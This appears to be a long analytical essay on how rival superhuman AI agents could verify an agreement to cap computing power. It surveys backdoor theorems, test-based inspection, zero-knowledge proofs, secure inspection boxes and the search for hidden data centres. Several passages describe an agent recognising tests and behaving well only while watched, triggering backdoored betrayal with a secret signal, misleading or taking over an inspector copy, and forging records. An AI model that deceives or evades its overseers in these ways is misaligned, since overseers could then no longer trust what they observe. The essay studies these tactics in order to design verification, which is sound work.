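*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

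They proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, A can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier that B can run but not look inside. B can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original. If B can also see every parameter and all the training data, A can still plant an undetectable backdoor, but they proved this only for certain simple kinds of model. This second proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently.

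The theorem shows that, at least for these models, an inspection that finds no backdoor doesn't prove there is none. It doesn't show that every network has a backdoor, or that nobody can find ordinary ones. It covers classifiers, not agents that act over many years, though it would be surprising if backdoors were easier to rule out in larger and messier systems.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 result for inspectors who can see everything covers only networks with one hidden layer. They also note that in one of its versions, an outsider without the secret can alter inputs at least as effectively as the person who has it. Their own theorem applies to networks with many layers, under three conditions:

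- The first layer compresses the input at random, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

When the first layer compresses enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which networks have the backdoor. But the backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also find such pairs by trying every input, but honestly trained networks contain them too, so finding one would not show that a network has the backdoor. The paper also suggests a benign use, in which whoever trained the network uses the secret to prove that they trained it, and nobody else can forge the proof. B would learn who trained the network, but not whether that agent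 still uses it.

One reply to these results is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that should add numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program work out *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the results. The program now works on random numbers, so an attacker who corrupted the answer for a particular *x* and *y* gains little. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

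This works because addition has a simple structure that relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. The researchers proved similar results for some other functions with simple structure. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the decision whether to keep to a treaty.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines when defence against a backdoor is possible, assuming the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the whole function from scratch, but defence is impossible for classes of function rich enough to hide how a program works. A general-purpose agent would probably need such a class.

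Most encouragingly, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor planted through poisoned training data can't stay hidden from a well-informed defender. In this kind of attack, the attacker labels some training examples to teach the network a secret trigger. If training on those examples taught the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

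The result has limits that A could exploit. It doesn't cover an attacker who sets a network's parameters directly or controls the randomness in training, and an agent that builds itself could do both. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Defenders today can collect these after an attack, but if setting off A's backdoor starts a war, B would need them beforehand.

A could instead prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, including that it chose its random numbers fairly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this workable when the trainer supplies only computing power, although producing the proof would take much more work than the training. It is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, and it would not work for an agent whose training ended before a treaty was considered.

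### Testing a copy

If B can't understand A's network, B could put a copy of A in staged situations and watch what the copy does. A comment on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that two neural networks of roughly human intelligence could do this, for instance by simulating each other in situations where the simulated network has an opportunity for betrayal.

Suppose A would exceed the cap in 5 per cent of situations of a certain kind. If the copy can't tell a test from reality, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests, so a clean record is strong evidence that A would exceed the cap less often than that. Suppose instead that the copy recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It then exceeds the cap in only 0.05 per cent of tests, and has a 95 per cent chance of passing all 100. If it recognises every test, it always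 passes, so B learns nothing however many tests it runs.

A superhuman agent would have many ways to recognise a test. To hide the test, B would have to simulate everything the copy could check, including the work of other superhuman agents, probably with less computing power than the real world provides. Even a perfect simulation might not be enough, because A could have built its network to break the agreement only after receiving a secret signal, which B would not know to include. This would be a backdoor, and the 2022 theorem is strongest against inspection by testing.

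B could try to make real situations look like tests. If A is never sure which it is in, it has to behave well in both. This might work for small violations, which A could commit on any ordinary day, but it is less likely to prevent a decisive attack, because A can wait until it is sure that the situation is real. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes a similar point about reputation: most agents would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do once the stakes are high.

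### Will it stay that way?

A could pass every inspection on Monday and install a different program on Tuesday. B could ask for new attestation every hour, or for a lock that accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new program also keeps to the cap. Such a lock would be practical for a short controller but not for a large neural network, since nobody knows how to write the proof for one.

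The parties could also forbid changes altogether. Another comment on the same essay suggests that an agent could publicly commit to using one network, perhaps on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The record would show which network A had promised to use, but B would still need attestation to know that A was using it. A frozen network also can't learn or fix its mistakes, so an agent that accepted the rule would fall further behind any rival outside the agreement. The agent's conduct could still change, because the same network can act differently when it has different memories.

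Before the inspection, A may also have built another agent, hidden a timer in a factory, or paid a third party to act on its behalf. The inspected program could still be genuine, properly attested and sincere, and it might contain no trace of the arrangement if A had deleted its memory of it. According to the essay, agents could leave out processes they had set in motion earlier, but a duty to disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

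Simple automatic devices are the easiest to verify, but they have this problem too. The essay's example is a Soviet system apparently designed to ensure nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. Such a device is predictable, but an intelligent agent still decides where to put it and what surrounds it. For example, if A's controller can cut the power to every machine on one grid, A can build its next machines on a different grid.

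### Rebuilding an agent so that others can read it

The main reply to these difficulties is that agents could make themselves more transparent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that superhuman agents might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves from simpler parts, and would have reason to if rivals offered better deals to agents they could read. In that case, early AI systems would be poor at making credible promises, but their successors would be much better at it.

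Current research suggests that many different models can often perform a task about equally well, and that some of them may be easy to understand. According to the essay, this probably does not extend to general intelligence, especially when agents compete and computing is expensive. The essay also considers agents made of separate modules that others could inspect one at a time, but an agent might use trustworthy modules for untrustworthy purposes.

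In the two-agent example, a working cap is worth 2 more to each agent than an arms race, so each could accept a loss of performance worth almost 2 and still be better off. Timing is a harder problem, because if A rebuilds itself first and B uses the delay to expand, A may get something like the −1 it gets when it alone keeps to the cap. Clifton sees this danger for early systems.

The agents could reduce the risk by rebuilding themselves in small steps, each waiting for the other to finish a step before starting the next. This would work only if each step made an agent readable enough for its rival to confirm that it had taken the step. If an agent becomes readable only when the whole redesign is finished, its rival can't check its progress during the redesign, when checking matters most.

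Agents outside the agreement could keep whatever design was fastest, so a permanent loss of performance would become a greater disadvantage as those agents grew. B would also have to know that A had shut down its old version. Even if B read every line of the new agent's code, the old version could still be running somewhere else.

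## Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Most of the checks described so far would show B a great deal about A, including some things that could help B attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal becomes much easier if inspection gives the inspector no military advantage. States have rarely had inspections that harmless, but AI agents might, because cryptographers know how to prove some statements without revealing anything else. This possibility is the best reason to think that agents could agree on limits where states have failed.

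### Proofs that reveal only their conclusion

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a post by the software security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two private numbers and publishes the result, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

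Suppose A has 400, 350 and 200 units of computing power at three sites, under a cap of 1,000. It can prove that it is within the cap without revealing the amount at any site or the total.

1. For each number *x*, A publishes a commitment, *g*<sup>*x*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>. Here *g* and *h* are public, *r* is a random number that A keeps secret, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The random *r* hides *x* completely. A can't later pretend that *x* was a different number unless it can solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard.
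2. B multiplies the three commitments. The exponents add up, so the result is a commitment to 950, although B can't see that number.
3. B divides *g*<sup>1000</sup> by this result and gets a commitment to A's unused allowance, which is 50.
4. A commits to the ten binary digits of the allowance, 0000110010. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make the number from step 3. Ten binary digits can't make a negative number, so A must be within the cap.

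The proofs in step 4 use exchanges like this one. Suppose a commitment hides a 0, so that it equals *h*<sup>*r*</sup>, and A wants to show that it knows *r*. A picks a new random number *k* and sends *h*<sup>*k*</sup>. B tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for *k* or *k* + *r*, and can check either answer by multiplication. If A doesn't know *r*, it can prepare for one of these questions but not both, so B catches it half the time. After 20 rounds, a cheat has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. B learns nothing about *r*, because in each round it sees only *k* or *k* + *r*, and each on its own is a random number. With a slightly longer exchange, A can prove that a digit is 0 or 1 without showing which.

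Software now exists that can produce proofs like this for almost any program, although it needs far more computing than running the program does.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Weapons inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures a warhead in detail but displays only a green or a red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out that such devices are complicated and hard for the two sides to trust. The host must be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit its measurements, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light.

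*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) sets out in full an alternative that avoids recording the secret at all. The protocol tests whether a warhead is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In a simplified example, a detector has three cells in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. With nothing in the way, each cell would collect 5,000 bubbles. The reference warhead blocks some of the neutrons, so the cells behind it would collect 3,000, 1,000 and 4,000.

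1. The host secretly preloads two detectors with 2,000, 4,000 and 1,000 bubbles, the number each cell needs to reach 5,000.
2. The inspector chooses at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test.
3. The host exposes both warheads to the same neutron beam. If they are identical, every cell ends up with about 5,000 bubbles, as if there had been no warhead there.
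4. If the host has removed material from the middle of the test warhead, so that 1,600 neutrons get through instead of 1,000, the middle cell shows 5,600. Random variation is only about 71, so the inspector will notice.

A dishonest host could preload one detector to suit a fake warhead, but half the time the inspector would put that detector behind the genuine warhead. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

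Philippe et al. (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, carried out the first experimental test. Their detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. However, the method keeps secrets only when the two objects match. If they differ, features of the object appear in the final image, so an honest host that positioned its warhead badly might accidentally reveal part of the design.

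A later experiment used neutrons that also reveal which isotopes an object contains. The host hides the warhead's composition by placing a filter in the beam and not telling the inspector what the filter is made of. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can still work out the combined mass of the warhead and filter, which gives an upper limit on the warhead's mass. Including one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make this limit too high to be useful.

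These methods also depend on practical details. Glaser told Physics World that his group needed to find out whether anyone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one, because a detectable difference would expose the secret pattern. In a 2015 review, Sandia National Laboratories approved of the last-minute random choice but noted that the parties would have to track the reference warhead continuously between inspections. AI agents could perhaps compare chips or weapons in the same way, but a match shows only that two objects are the same, so anything that matches a fake reference is also fake.

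### Computing with secret numbers

In secure joint computation, several parties combine their secrets and learn only the result. Suppose A, B and C hold 950, 800 and 700 units, and a treaty caps their combined holdings at 2,500.

1. Each agent splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, counting only the last four digits. A might choose 4,210, 8,377 and 8,363, which add up to 20,950.
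2. Each agent keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each agent adds up the three parts it now has and publishes the subtotal.
4. The last four digits of the combined subtotals are 2,450, so the three agents are within the cap.

B has seen only one of A's three parts, which is a random number. But B learns that A and C together hold 1,650, and if B and C pooled what they knew, they could work out A's holdings. A longer calculation could reveal whether the total was within the cap and nothing else.

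Two rivals, A and B, could also use joint computation to check for hidden machines. Suppose B has a secret list of places where it suspects A keeps machines, and A has a secret register of its sites. They could find out whether every place on B's list is in A's register, without B learning where A's other sites are or A learning what B has been watching.

These methods suit short, exact calculations, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether an unusual power reading has an innocent explanation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a capable AI model could handle problems that are currently infeasible with cryptography. The model would act as a go-between, with strict limits on its inputs and outputs and no memory of the exchange.

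### An inspector that forgets

B might want a copy of itself as the go-between. The copy would enter a sealed computer and read all of A's accounts, sensor records and code. It might find that A holds 950 units and that the cooling at one of A's sites is about to fail. It would report only a single bit, "yes, within the cap", and the computer would then erase the copy.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests a version in which copies of both agents inspect each other inside a secure box. If any copy tries to send out something the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything in it, so the erased copy, unlike a human inspector, can't remember the cooling problem.

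People have already built simple versions of this. Baker and colleagues describe hardware on which two parties can run a test after examining the test program's code. If the program can only output "pass" or "fail", it can leak little information. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar tools in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate AI models confidentially.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies the idea to an inventor who won't describe an invention before being paid and an investor who won't pay before hearing about it. AI agents negotiate for them inside secure hardware. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that this setup prevents the investor from taking the invention without paying, so the inventor does best by telling their agent to disclose everything.

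Rival agents would have to agree on who builds the box in which B's copy inspects A's code and records. A might alter the copy or fake its answer if A owns the box, and B might keep what the copy learns if B owns it. Because the copy has to read all of A's records, A could also plant material in them to mislead it or take it over. B would still need a way to tell whether the code and records in the box were genuine.

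### Telling a rival your weak point

Sometimes B has to reveal a dangerous secret to reach a deal. The following example adapts DiGiovanni and Clifton's dispute between two countries to A and B, using invented numbers. The prize is worth 100, and fighting costs each side 20. There is a 20 per cent chance that B is strong. B would win a fight 70 per cent of the time if it is strong and 30 per cent of the time if it is weak. Only B knows which it is.

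Fighting is worth 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. If A offers B 50, B always accepts, and A gets 50. If A offers only 10, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and A averages 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. So A offers 10, and they fight a fifth of the time.

A strong B could prevent this by proving its strength, but an inspection would also show A which of two places is B's weak point. In a surprise attack on the weak point, A would gain 10 and B would lose 30. A would lose 15 by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack as long as it has to guess. If a strong B lets inspectors in, A will raise its offer to 50 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 20, so B would rather refuse inspection and fight.

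DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a program that decides what to do and what to reveal, depending on the other side's program.

- B's program reveals B's strength and weak point only if A's program is bound to give a strong B 60 and a weak B 15, and never to attack the weak point.
- A's program keeps to those terms only if B's program reveals the truth and accepts them.
- If either side submits anything else, the other reveals nothing and fights.

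A now averages 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76, up from 74. A strong B gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak B gets 15 instead of 10. Backing out means a fight, which would be worth an average of 42 to A and no more to B than it was before. The programs are therefore in equilibrium, and nobody wastes anything on fighting.

In the general model, every party can have secrets, and each reveals them only to parties whose programs are bound to the agreed outcome. If one party deviates, the others still share their secrets with each other so they can punish it effectively, but reveal nothing to the deviator.

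DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each party expects at least what it could secure while the others punished it in this way. Some of these outcomes are always efficient, meaning no change could help one party without hurting another. Earlier models without verified disclosure ruled out many efficient deals, because a weak B would have claimed to be strong to get the 60. Here a false claim wouldn't work, because A's program gives B the 60 only if B has proved it is strong.

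They also wrote a program that can do this even when the other side's program isn't an exact copy. It extends the ε-grounded FairBot, so it sometimes cooperates without checking, which makes it slightly exploitable. With ε at 0.01, a cheat could gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The programs really control what the parties do.
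- Nobody can fake what they reveal.
- A party can show the program that governs its decisions without exposing its secrets in the process.
- Before anyone reveals anything, the parties agree on how likely each possible secret is.
- They trust a common source of random numbers.
- They have settled on the same outcome to aim for.

DiGiovanni and Clifton call the model an idealized standard and say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the abilities it requires. The first assumption is especially demanding because the model's game ends after one decision, whereas in practice A might remember B's weak point for years and rewrite its program in the meantime. A secure box that revealed B's strength but not its weak point would be safer, since A would have nothing to misuse.

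### What a proof leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the exact statement the parties wrote down. In 2026 Google used one to show that it had found a way for a quantum computer to break a common kind of cryptography with fewer resources, without revealing the method. Trail of Bits found bugs in the program that defined what Google was proving, and used them to produce a false proof that Google's software accepted. The underlying cryptography had worked as intended. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs "redistribute trust" from subject experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. A superhuman agent would have strong reason to look for such bugs before agreeing to a proof system, and to keep quiet about any it found.

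The numbers that go into a proof also have to be true. A's proof that its three sites are within the cap would look just as valid if one of them really held 4,000 units, or if A had a fourth site. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can verify all statements whose truth depends on outside measurements, even with much more time for checking. One of its examples is a company that wants to show that a secret molecule passes laboratory tests. A partner needs a sample to repeat the tests, and can work out the molecule's structure from it.

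The problem disappears if the laboratory signs its results, because the company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results for a suitable molecule. For a resource cap, a power meter or a chip counter at each site might play the laboratory's role. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the readings from B, but B would have to trust the device to sign only true readings, and A would have to trust it not to pass them to B.

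### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

If B could choose its own questions, it could find out A's exact holdings. It could ask whether A has more than 500 units, then more than 250 or 750, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions can find any number up to 1,000. A should therefore answer only questions that the treaty fixes in advance.

Even fixed questions can leak information. Suppose A must prove that it is following the rules each time it starts a large computation. The proofs reveal nothing about the computations, but their dates show how often A runs them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, warns that a series of such reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, they might also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.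 B can store the reports and analyse them again when it has better methods, so A has to consider what B might infer years later.

Daley therefore wants both sides to test in advance how much each monitoring method reveals, including under repeated questions. This is hard to do. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between finding one prompt that makes a language model leak a secret and certifying that no prompt in a given set is likely to. A would need such a certificate for an inspector copy, and a search that finds no leaks doesn't provide one.

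Sometimes the statement being proved reveals sensitive information. Craig Gidney, who worked on Google's secret quantum method, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that an outside researcher matched it about two months after the proof appeared. Gidney argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it, although the proof may not have helped much in this case because Google's earlier papers contained the main ideas. If A proved that it could do all its work with half the usual computing power, B would learn that such an improvement was possible and worth looking for.

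In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement can survive inspections that help the inspector slightly, so proofs that leak a little information could still be safe enough where ordinary inspections were not. However, A has to estimate the leak without knowing how good B is at analysis.

### When the mathematics fails

Most of these proofs are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard for the other party to solve. AI systems began to find weaknesses in such problems in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. An AI model found the attack in 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the number of steps needed to recover the secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The model also slightly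 improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function that many zero-knowledge systems use.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in the mathematics behind part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws don't affect the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies have not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether any zero-knowledge system relies on the same mathematics.

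These discoveries show that years of human review are weak evidence that a more capable party can't break a system, though none is known to have broken a zero-knowledge proof. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who is more hopeful. Green thinks AI attacks could leave people with better-tested problems and more confidence in them, unless AI undermines them all. That would help agents of similar ability that had all tested the same systems, but it would help much less if one agent was far ahead and kept its discoveries to itself.

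The consequences depend on which side makes the discovery. In the example with three sites, the random numbers hide A's holdings however much computing power B has. But if A learned to solve the underlying problem, it could change the numbers in its commitments, and all of B's checks would still succeed. Other kinds of commitment prevent A from lying, however capable it is, but a breakthrough would let B read A's secrets, including those in old proofs B had stored. No commitment scheme can protect both sides against unlimited computing power.

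Some of the other methods avoid this risk. The warhead comparison relies on physics, and the calculation with three agents needs only random numbers and two agents that don't pool what they know. But with only two agents, most joint computations rely on hard problems.

A and B could require a separate proof in each of several proof systems based on different mathematics, so that a cheater would have to break all of them. But if the systems relied on hard mathematical problems to protect A's secrets, B could read those secrets by breaking any one system.

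## Whether hidden resources could be found between superhuman adversaries

No proof about A's declared sites can show that A has no others. B therefore has to search for undeclared machines while A tries to hide them. Greater capability would help both, and it isn't obvious which it would help more.

The lower the cap, the better detection has to be, because a hidden reserve of a given size gives a larger relative advantage. If each agent may hold a million units of computing power, a secret 10,000 adds 1 per cent to the holdings of an agent at the cap. If each may hold only 10,000, the same reserve doubles that agent's holdings.

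### The case for detection

Large holdings of chips need a lot of power. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of H100 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can see the transmission lines that supply such a site, and Scher and colleagues doubt that any large data centre today relies on buried lines.

Getting rid of the heat takes bulky equipment. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes clusters of cooling towers with large round fans, rows of backup generators, and substations full of transformers, all visible from above. Images from different dates also show a site under construction. At the two sites in the report, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, the images did not always match what the companies had announced, so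 a searcher can use them to check the owner's account. The method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

Buying machines also leaves records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, used trade, company and government records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China.

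Finally, A has to conceal every trace of a hidden site, because B needs to find only one. Suppose a site leaves 20 independent traces, and A has a 95 per cent chance of concealing each. A's chance of concealing all of them is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent.

Concealment can also make secret work less efficient. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), researchers used a power meter to look for secret training at a data centre that was supposedly only running finished models. The meter exposed most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise they found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but the training then needed 93 per cent more computing. An agent using this disguise would get only about half as much training from the same computing.

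### What searchers can find today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to find.

The figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. An H100 and its share of the server use about a kilowatt, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten then looked at how the outward signs of a data centre change with its size.

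| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. Power use is less distinctive. An electricity company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily.

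The estimate rests on one small study. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a search that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the threshold is likely to rise. If chips' performance per watt keeps improving at its present rate, in three years a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres.

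Even the present threshold is far above what some proposals would restrict. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs larger than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform in about 28 hours.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone was actively hiding machines, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They estimate a rough upper limit by accounting for chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for. Locating chips is also harder than identifying their owners. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total, though it didn't look for smaller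 sites.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, are more optimistic. They write that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. But 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for twenty sites at the detection threshold. Such a reserve would matter far more if everyone else had stopped growing than if they were still growing fast.

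Smuggling shows how large a hidden flow of AI chips can become. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite US export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. About half of those come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server company Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

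These numbers don't measure how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also notes that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That helps prosecutors, but the chips have already arrived by then, and investigators may not learn where they are.

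### The case for concealment

An agent hiding computing power can divide its machines among sites too small to stand out. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that technical checks alone would not catch training spread over many small sites, but that a chip register combined with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could.

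MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that scattering resources across more sites takes more money and more technicians, any of whom might report the operation, and that evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others. This is a good argument about companies and governments, but a weaker one about an agent that needs no human staff.

A similar problem affects methods that rely on cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) shows how these companies could pool their records to spot a customer who splits one large job into many small ones. The method assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and that those companies know who their customers are. They would have no records of jobs that an agent runs on its own machines.

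Ordinary activity also helps hide resources. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether anyone could detect a 150 to 200 megawatt data centre on the seabed. In most open coastal water, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so B would know that something was there but not that it was a data centre.

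Records can be false. Gregory Allen testified to the US Congress that smugglers used false hardware identities to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. A superhuman agent could presumably forge far better records. However, the seller, the shipper and the bank also keep records of a purchase, and A would have to make its forgeries agree with documents it can't alter or may not have seen.

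If B relies on instruments on A's land, A may also find a way to make them show no activity, and B will wrongly conclude that A is complying. B's own satellites would be harder to tamper with, but they detect less.

If the agents can build in space, B may also have to search a vast area. A 10-megawatt site would give off about as much heat as a dark rock 100 metres across absorbs from the Sun at Earth's distance, and the solar system has a great many rocks of that size. Each time the search radius doubles, B has eight times the volume to cover, and a site at the edge looks a quarter as bright.

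All of this assumes that a dangerous agent needs substantial equipment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to find rogue AI agents from public information, assumes that such an agent would need observable infrastructure and would behave differently from people using AI. It acknowledges that either assumption could be wrong.

### Physics, skill and who moved first

The premises about power and heat depend on physics, so cunning can't make them false, but the minimum energy that physics requires for computation is very low. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. An H100 uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each 16-bit operation. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, hardware at Landauer's limit could in principle do the work of 10,000 H100s, which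 draw 7 megawatts, on about 30 watts. Nobody knows how close to this limit a superhuman engineer could get. The physical case for detection, which is strong for today's hardware, is therefore much less certain for hardware that such an engineer might design.

Whether A can forge records, corrupt sensors and blend in depends on its skill relative to B's. In the example with 20 traces, A slips up once on average and has a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden. If B learns to check ten times as many traces while A learns to slip up a tenth as often, A still slips up once on average, and its chance of staying hidden is 37 per cent. Equal progress on both sides would therefore change little. If only A improves, its chance rises to 90 per cent, and if only B does, it falls to almost nothing.

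Assuming that the traces are independent is optimistic for B, though, because one agent plans the whole operation, and whatever lets it fool one kind of search may help it fool several.

Whether hidden resources could be found depends partly on whether they were built before monitoring began. Teague and colleagues found that a seabed data centre would be much easier to notice during construction than afterwards, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and few of those can lay the power cables it would need. If the work was finished before monitoring began, the searchers would have missed their best chance to find it. Repairs might still reveal the site, though better hardware would need fewer of them. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and much of the maintenance on such clusters requires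 someone on site.

B can also store satellite images, trade records and sensor readings before it has any reason to suspect A. A can't alter copies that B already holds, and B can search them again whenever its methods improve. Chip tracking also benefits from an early start. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to find hidden machines only once, when the agreement begins.

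General progress therefore seems likely to help concealment more than detection, because better hardware and software shrink the reserve that A needs to hide. Detection could keep its advantage if tracking started early, while useful reserves were still large and there were few factories. This is a judgement about trends in human technology, and a new kind of sensor or way of making chips could overturn it.

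### How many sites to inspect

Suppose B has a list of 1,000 possible sites, A is breaking the agreement at 10 of them, and inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If they choose 100 sites at random, the chance that they miss all ten is

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35.

They therefore find at least one about 65 per cent of the time.

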